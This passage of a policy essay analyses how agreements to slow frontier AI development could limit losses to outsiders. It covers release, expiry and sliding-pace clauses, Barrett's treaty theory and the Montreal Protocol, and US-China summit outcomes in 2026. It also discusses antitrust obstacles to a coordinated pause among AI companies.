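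He does not say how large a lead must be for restraint to be worthwhile. He calculates that in an ideal world where everyone slowed down together, a year's delay would be worth it if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. That is a low bar, but the calculation leaves out rivals who keep going. In practice, he wants decisions made stage by stage, with standards that can change if projects outside the agreement are catching up. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development, but as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

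## Which clauses reduce the loss to outsiders?

Negotiators can write conditions like Lifland's into an agreement, so that its burden starts, shrinks or ends depending on what outsiders do. They can also make staying out less profitable. The examples below again use signatories who lead by six months and slow to half speed while outsiders carry on. If outsiders copied nothing, they would catch up in a year.

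### Waiting for enough competitors

An entry-into-force clause keeps the terms from binding anyone until enough competitors have signed. Anthropic took this approach in June when it offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same. Its main condition, quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), is that "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agree to stop on the same terms.

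If an agreement takes effect only after certain countries ratify it, signatories lose no ground to outsiders while they wait, but they gain no safety either, and the wait can be very long. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it has still not done so, because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

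Basing the threshold for starting the agreement on computing power instead of the number of countries would take away any single country's veto, but it would do little to protect signatories from Chinese free-riding. Parrack estimates that the United States has 90% of the two countries' combined computing power, so a two-thirds threshold would let the agreement start without China. To prevent this, the clause has to name China, which gives Beijing the veto again. A sensible compromise is to start the less burdensome terms, such as testing, at once and make only the limit on pace wait for China.

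### Release, expiry and a sliding pace

Signatories who don't want to wait can limit their loss in other ways. A release clause frees them from the term if an outsider comes within a set distance, say three months. An expiry date ends the term unless they renew it. They can also tie their pace to the size of the lead. If $L$ is the lead in months, they might develop at speed

$$s = 1 - \frac{L - 3}{6}$$

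which is half speed at a six-month lead and full speed at three months. The table shows the lead after one year, using the earlier formula in which outsiders who copy slow down when the leaders do.

| Clause added to a half-speed limit | Outsiders copy nothing | Half of outsiders' speed comes from copying |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gone | 3 months |
| Release at a three-month lead | 3 months | 3 months |
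| Expiry after four months | 4 months | 5 months |
| Pace tied to the lead | 3.4 months | 4.1 months |

Each clause saves part of the lead by giving up part of the slowdown. Without copying, a pace tied to the lead can delay the signatories by at most three months in total, however long the agreement lasts. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow only by as much as they lead has the same limit.

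A release clause also depends on measuring the lead correctly, and the 2026 estimates range from four to eight months. If evaluators put the lead at eight months when it was really four, signatories at half speed would wait ten months for their release, by which time they would be a month behind. The sliding pace is just as sensitive to the estimate, since the formula gives 17% of full speed for an eight-month lead and 83% for a four-month one. Both sides would have reasons to mislead the evaluators. A signatory that wanted to be released could exaggerate a Chinese model's abilities, as critics fear companies will under the competitor clauses in their own frameworks. An outsider that wanted the signatories to stay slow could keep its best model private. Having a government body such as CAISI measure the lead on a fixed schedule would address the exaggeration but not the hidden model.

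A release clause would also lift the limits just when a rival's progress put the signatories under the most pressure to cut precautions. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of the AI race, a leader that knows its rival's strength takes fewer precautions as the rival gets closer.

An expiry date is by far the easiest of these clauses to apply because it doesn't require measuring anybody's progress. But signatories can buy chips and design large training runs during the term, then start all the runs at once when it ends. If they renew the term, they lose more ground. In the example, signatories lose two months of their lead in each four-month term, so three terms in a row would use it up.

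### Checking compliance

A signatory that cheats gains ground just as an outsider does. Its gain is the difference in speed multiplied by the time before anyone notices. If the agreed pace is half speed and inspectors need three months to catch a company running at full speed, the company gains a month and a half of full-speed progress.

In his September essay, Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment on pace and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. American companies have begun to admit them. But Beijing probably wouldn't let METR's staff work inside Moonshot, nor would Washington let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, so an agreement with China would have to rely more on what outsiders can check from a distance. They can see when a company releases a model, and they can partly track large data centers through power use and chip sales,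 although smuggled chips make the count unreliable. They would struggle to tell whether a laboratory had waited 14 days before letting its researchers use a new model. The terms that slow development most directly are therefore among the hardest to verify abroad.

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact can work without trust if it combines shared warning signs with enforceable brakes, and if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures before either side commits to anything. Preparation requires little, and without it neither government could accept a limit on the pace of AI development even if it wanted one.

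### Barrett's theory and the Montreal Protocol

Release clauses limit what signatories lose. The economist Scott Barrett studied the other half of the problem, how to stop outsiders from gaining. No world government can force a country to keep a treaty, so he asked which treaties are self-enforcing, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

A simple version of Barrett's argument has ten identical countries. Each loses 5 by holding back from some dangerous activity, and each country's restraint is worth 2 to every country, including itself. If all ten hold back, each gets 10 × 2 − 5 = 15. A country that leaves while the others stay gets 9 × 2 = 18, so the full agreement does not hold. An agreement of three does, because each member gets 1, and if one left, the other two would lose more than they gained and would give up. The seven outsiders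 get 6 each. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett found that treaties of this kind tend to achieve least when countries have the most to gain from cooperating.

Trade can change the result. Suppose trade between any two countries is worth 1.5 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. The table gives the payoff to a country deciding whether to join.

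| Countries already in | Stays out, trade open | Joins, trade open | Stays out, members refuse to trade | Joins, members refuse to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 18 | 15 | 4.5 | 15 |

An outsider prefers to stay out when the treaty has five members but prefers to join once it has six, as does every country after it. When every country has joined, there is nobody left to refuse trade with, so the members lose nothing from the restriction. A clause on entry into force keeps a few early members from cutting off their own trade before the treaty is large enough to draw others in.

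The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. A year later, its members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries that had stayed out, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. A country that refused to join could no longer take over the production that members were giving up. To make joining more attractive, members gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Protocol.

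### Why the comparison with AI breaks down

Only two countries, the United States and China, matter much at the frontier of AI, so there is no large group of smaller countries to recruit one by one. American restrictions on trade with China would be one side of a trade war, since China could retaliate.

Staying out of an AI agreement also brings a different kind of gain than staying out of the Montreal Protocol did. Countries outside the Protocol hoped to sell chemicals to members, and customs officers could stop the shipments. A Chinese laboratory that keeps working while Americans slow down gains mainly in capability, which it can use at home. Trade restrictions can slow that gain by keeping chips and chipmaking machines out of China, but they cannot reverse it. The United States already imposes some of these restrictions without any agreement.

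Trade restrictions are better suited to limiting the loss of customers to outsiders. Signatories could require any model sold in their countries to meet the agreement's terms, wherever its developer is. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out that in 2026 the U.S. administration, after pushback from American technology companies, instead exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing models before release. American models therefore faced more restrictions in their home market than Chinese ones. Ending the exemption would not take research time away from American laboratories. But customs checks cannot stop downloads, and buyers outside the signatory countries could still use any model.

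Chemical companies also had substitutes to sell. A phase-out opened a market for these substitutes, which gave some producers a reason to support it. No company has a safer product that does the same work as a frontier model, so a slowdown offers the industry much less.

### Trading throttling for pacing

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from the premise that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Throttling would restrict the trade Chinese AI depends on, most obviously in chips.

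The premise makes sense because a speed limit that slows both countries equally keeps the United States just as far ahead. If both slow to half speed, China needs 12 months instead of six to reach the present American level.

Gan's two-country game shows how a threat of throttling could change Beijing's decision. In the game, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country because it leaves them with equal control over what follows, while a race is worth 1.0. If China expected a pause to leave it with no control, the pause would be worth only 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.7, and China would rather race. But if throttling would cut China's expected share of control in a race from a half to a quarter, the race would be worth 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.25) − 0.8 = 0.4, and China would prefer the pause even if it expected no control afterward.

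In the same game, a small concession would work as well as a threat. China would accept the pause, even without throttling, if it expected to get more than about 8% of the control. The 8% figure depends on how much Gan assumes a country cares about catastrophe. A government that valued control more, or doubted the danger, would want a larger share.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and recent American policy gives Beijing reasons for doubt. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. By December it had approved a more capable chip, the H200. A government that has sold exceptions to its own controls will have a harder time convincing others that it will tighten them. Carrying out a very broad threat would also hurt the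 country that made it. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that full separation from the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

China can also reduce its exposure and retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that China's internet regulator told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia chips, which suggests that Beijing would accept some delay to depend less on American suppliers. When Trump raised tariffs, China threatened to restrict exports of heavy rare earth metals and magnets. The escalation that followed lasted until Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to mutual concessions, according to Third Way, a Washington think tank. The episode supports Goldstein and Salib in one respect, since pressure did end in a deal, but it also means that Washington would have to make concessions. China's leverage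 might even help a pacing agreement. In Gan's game, the United States is as tempted as China to cheat on a mutual pause, and control of rare earths would give Beijing a way to punish American cheating.

Others want to keep safety out of the trade dispute. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, argues that talks on extreme risks must be separate from the economic contest, because otherwise those risks become something to bargain with. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects "chips for safety" deals, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese safety promises, and considers a grand bargain on AI neither realistic nor desirable. Scott Alexander's estimate of the loss from selling chips supports Carnegie on that point. He put it at eight months or more, which is longer than most estimates of the whole lead. A narrow conversation of the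 kind Carnegie favors could produce shared tests or warnings, but it seems unlikely to produce a limit on pace, which China has the least reason to accept without getting something in return.

### How Beijing sees pacing

Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay support the premise about second place. The essay urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, and to act against smugglers and Chinese use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry condemned the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

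In Qi's *Global Times* article, experts argue that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to are both trying to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks officials pursue that aim openly, while technology companies call for a slowdown to stop Chinese competitors from closing the gap. He predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge.

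*Global Times* is a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of the position Beijing wants to project than of what its negotiators would accept. Ma's prediction proved wrong two months later, when Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run. His account of American motives is better supported. Amodei promises that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, and Anthropic's May paper starts from the position that democracies must lead in AI. A Chinese official who read both would reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to keep China behind.

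Beijing has also hinted at its conditions for discussing AI rules. In a post translated by the Center for American Progress, the state broadcaster CCTV says Washington should separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition" and prove that any rules work equally well against its own companies. The think tank considers the second condition largely met, since the US government has restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but none by Chinese developers. It also thinks the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because an AI system out of control could threaten its rule, and the Party probably expects such a system to come from an American laboratory in a hurry. But a government that mainly fears American accidents would want the Americans to slow down whether or not it did, so this fear is as much a motive to free-ride as to make a deal.

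### Amodei's levels of agreement

Amodei does not expect to get everything from China at once. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his levels of agreement with rival states, starting with what he thinks most feasible:

- A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons or helping users to make them.
- Testing models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body.
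- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

This is also roughly the order of the terms by how much they burden the signatories. A ban on helping to make biological weapons requires filters that the leading American companies already use. Testing takes days or weeks. Under a speed limit, signatories can lose more ground every month. Governments, like companies, find the least burdensome terms easiest to sign.

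A ban on dangerous uses would burden the two sides unequally. Chinese developers cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it, so they might have to withhold some models to comply, and open models are central to China's strategy. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts heard a hint of such restrictions in a speech in which Xi said AI must be "always under human control".

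China's signature matters most for the speed limit, because it would stop the lead over China from shrinking. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage, which is much more plausible if China slows down too.

He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country able to deter the other. But a country with fewer missiles than the cap could keep building until it reached the cap, whereas a country behind in AI would stay behind under a common speed limit. A common ceiling, at which both countries stop until they can show that it is safe to go on, would be closer to the missile treaties. China would have more reason to sign it, but the United States would lose its lead while it waited at the ceiling.

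### What Trump and Xi settled

Expectations for the September summit in Washington were low. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for agreement on the most dangerous risks. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, took a similar view. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

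The Center for American Progress asked for five results from the September talks: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a declaration that research on controlling AI should be public, and a joint statement by the two presidents. The summit produced the channel and a promise of regular talks. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety.

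The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account repeated Xi's phrase about human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent claimed both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

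| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI | What it would cover |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents and regular talks | What counts as an incident and who must report it |
| Shenzhen, November | A need for "joint guardrails", according to Trump | What the guardrails are |

Neither country has accepted a limit on its models or its pace, so no international agreement contains any of the protective clauses yet. The nearest precedent for the Shenzhen talks came in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not an AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that agreement as a starting point for further ones. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that it is a template, because harder agreements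 would constrain China's development of AI, which Beijing is far less likely to accept. It notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after the crisis, they agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Chinese leaders have not been through a comparable crisis.

### Why companies may not be able to agree among themselves

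American companies might also struggle to write protective clauses into an agreement of their own. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they condemn a few kinds whatever the reasons behind them, including agreements to limit output. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause has that form, because competitors promise one another not to develop or release products.

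A pause holds only if each company commits firmly, notifies the others when a model fails a test, lets someone verify its conduct and faces consequences if it breaks its word. Felstead argues that each of these features would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A company that paused on its own, under public pressure, would run little legal risk but achieve little. Alaga and Schuett's version with a single auditor is easier to defend because each company signs a contract with the auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

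Clauses against free-riding could add to the evidence that companies acted together. A contract that takes effect once named rivals have signed would be hard to present as a set of independent decisions. Companies that agreed to refuse business to developers outside the pact would risk a second charge, because courts have also condemned some group boycotts. In practice, only governments could impose the penalties in Barrett's scheme.

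A court may rule against a pause even if its purpose is safety. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered public safety, the Supreme Court called the argument an assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead allows that judges might be more lenient about catastrophic risks. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow a lenient federal policy.

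ABC News reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety. He is probably right about testing and audits, since they don't limit what anyone produces. Amodei, who wants limits on pace, concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The legal risk is therefore greatest for the terms that would slow signatories the most.

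A law from Congress requiring developers to stop at stated capability thresholds would remove most of the problem, because a company that stopped would be obeying the law and a plaintiff would have no conspiracy to prove. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) proposes smaller remedies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research milder antitrust treatment, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could amend it to allow restrictions tied to a specific safety trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, for a limited time and subject to review. It could also exempt the sharing of information about AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade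 Commission could replace the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies could also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Another advantage of a statute over these remedies is that it could include conditions on foreign competitors that companies cannot safely negotiate among themselves. It could apply the same rules to every model sold in the United States, and let a government body lift a limit on pace when Chinese models came within a set distance of American ones.
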